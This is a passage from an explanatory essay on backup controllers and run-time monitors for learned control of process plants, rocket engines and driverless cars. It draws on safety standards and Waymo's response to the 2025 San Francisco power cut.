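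Under the standard, the analysis also can't assume that the ordinary controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), unless the plant builds that controller to the safety standard too. Plants don't have to prove that the ordinary controller is nearly perfect, so a learned one is easier to introduce there than on an aircraft.

It can still make the plant more dangerous by relying on the safety system too often. If hidden faults disable the safety system at a rate $s$, mechanics test it at intervals of $T$, and the controller needs rescuing at a rate $D$, accidents occur at a rate of

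$$H = s\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-DT}}{DT}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that a rescue is needed after a hidden fault and before the next test. With the same SIL 2 hardware, one hidden fault per century and yearly tests, a controller that needs rescuing once in ten years causes an accident about once in 2,100 years, while one that needs rescuing ten times a year causes an accident about once in 110 years.

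The international guidance on AI in safety systems, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), classifies AI by how close it is to the safety function. The categories range from AI that makes decisions within the function to AI that has no influence on it. An intermediate category covers AI that is outside the function but can affect it indirectly, which describes the reactor's controller quite well. The report also describes designs in which a conventional function supervises the AI or takes over from it. It sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

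The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI inside the safety function to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. For learned control of electric motors, Fraunhofer IKS (2025), a German research institute, discusses monitoring and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as run-time measures.

There is usually plenty of time for a shutdown. Engineers work out how long the process takes to go from a fault to an accident, and the shutdown has to finish within that time. A large tank that is slowly overfilling may take many minutes. An explosion in a pipe may take milliseconds, in which case the plant needs a different defence, such as a stronger pipe.

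### Driverless cars and the minimal-risk manoeuvre

A driverless car that can't continue its trip is supposed to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and parking. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the result a minimal risk condition. A level 4 car has to reach it without help, because there may be nobody on board who can drive.

But stopping isn't always safe. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo robotaxis stopped where they were with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them.

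The cars could detect dark traffic lights and were programmed to treat them as four-way stops. eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes a Waymo statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car could also send the company a request to confirm that its choice was safe, and so many cars did this at once that some had to wait for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

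A shared backup like this can work well on an ordinary day and fail when every car needs it at once. Suppose, for example, that the remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 130. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait six minutes for a reply. The power cut was also a common cause, since it created the extra requests and damaged the network that carried them.

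Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively" (*Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). That is probably sensible, but it makes safety depend more on the automated driver and less on the backup, the opposite of what run-time assurance is meant to do.

Smith, a legal scholar, draws a different lesson in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Smith has argued for four years that J3016 needs a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition", and the power cut is a strong argument for one. Without one, a company can describe almost any stop as a minimal risk condition, including a stop in a live traffic lane that might block a fire engine.

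#### Why the monitor has to see almost as well as the driver

Part of a car's monitor is easy to build. A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes at a rate $a$ after a delay $t$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay before it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h it needs about 78 metres. A short, fully traceable program could check that the clear road ahead is always at least as long as the car's stopping distance at its current speed.

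The program needs to know where the clear road ends, though, and that is the hardest part of driving. An engine has a sensor for core speed, but a car has no sensor that directly measures the distance to the nearest hazard. A simple monitor could use radar or laser ranging to look for anything solid ahead, which would catch some serious mistakes, such as failing to notice a parked lorry. But a cloud of steam may look solid, and a flooded road may look clear. If the monitor brakes hard for every cloud of steam on a motorway, it will cause crashes.

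Other dangers depend on what an object is and what it is signalling. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, is examining reports that Waymo cars in Austin passed school buses stopped to load or unload children. The lane beside a stopped bus can be empty, so a monitor that measured only distances would let the car pass. To stop the car, the monitor would have to recognise the bus and interpret its signals. It would then be a second perception system, probably a learned one, with much the same certification problem as the first.

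A second perception system is still worth having if it makes different mistakes from the first. However, fog, glare and heavy rain can affect both at once, and separate power supplies don't help with that.

### Machines that can stop and machines that must keep running

These machines differ most in whether they can stop safely. If stopping is safe, the backup only has to control the machine long enough to stop it. A false alarm then wastes time and money but rarely kills anyone, so the designers can set the alarm to go off early.

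If the machine has to keep running, the backup must be a working controller that can operate it for hours, and false alarms do more harm than they would on a machine that can be shut down.

Whether a machine can safely stop can depend on what it is doing at the time. A rocket engine can stop on the test stand but perhaps not during a landing, and a car can stop safely in a quiet street but not in a tunnel. A chemical reactor may need cooling long after the feed valve has closed, because the chemicals inside keep reacting. The operator then needs both a shutdown system for the feed and a dependable controller for the cooling.

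| Condition | Jet engine | Rocket engine | Process plant | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable danger limits | Mostly; stall margin needs an estimate | Mostly; instability is hard to forecast | Usually: temperature, pressure, level | Only partly; depends on perception |
| Simple controller suffices | Yes | At steady thrust; doubtful for landing | Yes, often just a valve | For braking, but not for choosing where to stop |
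| Time to switch | Usually seconds | Sometimes a fraction of a second | Often seconds to minutes | Often about a second |
| Separate sensors and power | Possible, but adds weight | Easy on a stand, costly in flight | Normal practice | Possible, but weather affects all sensors |
| Tolerable degraded state | Reduced thrust, or one engine off | Shutdown on a stand; often none in flight | Usually shutdown | Parked off the road |

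A backup controller suits a process plant best, even better than it suits a jet engine. A plant that can stop safely is therefore a good place to gain experience with learned controllers, and so is a rocket test stand. A backup suits a driverless car least. It may still prevent many crashes, but it can't provide most of the argument that the car is safe.

### What transfers without a backup

Several parts of the aviation regime don't depend on a fallback controller, so the makers of all these machines can use them.

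Hazard classification is already common. Industrial plants use safety integrity levels (SILs), and the car industry's ISO 26262 has a similar scale. ISO 26262 bases its ratings partly on how easily a driver could control the situation, so its categories need care when applied to a robotaxi, which has no driver.

Configuration control means keeping a record of exactly which software version each machine is running. Waymo used such records in May 2026, when it recalled 3,791 cars (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*) that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo owned every car and knew what software each one had, so it could identify the affected vehicles, all of which had already received an interim remedy. For a learned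 controller, these records should also cover the weights and the training data.

Public reporting of the recall also lets engineers elsewhere learn that a better sensor would not have fixed the problem, because the software had detected the water. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, similarly asked Waymo about its problem with school buses in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to find out how widespread it was.

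Staged approval also transfers well to other machines. DLR went through comparable stages, although no regulator required it to. It first let a trained controller run a combustion chamber on pressurised nitrogen, without combustion (DLR, 2021). In late 2022, a network controlled only LUMEN's oxygen pump, using two valves, and its average error in one 85-second test was well below 1%. Control of the whole engine followed in 2024. California also stages approval of driverless cars, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public service.

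Other parts of the regime depend on institutions that aviation took decades to build. A regulator must examine the evidence before an aircraft engine can enter service. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts after something has gone wrong. IEC 61511 requires an independent assessment of a plant's safety system, but the assessor may work for the plant's owner. A manufacturer in either industry could produce the paperwork DO-178C requires, but no outsider would have the power to reject it.

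A comparable service record is even harder to build up. A launcher with nine engines that each burn for three minutes would accumulate 45 engine hours a year if it flew 100 times, compared with 6 million for the fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example. Many process plants are one of a kind, so experience with one reactor may be of little use in assessing another.

Robotaxi fleets are large and gain experience quickly, but their software also changes quickly. Three days after the San Francisco power cut, Waymo was already rolling out an update to every car, so the old version's record no longer fully applied.
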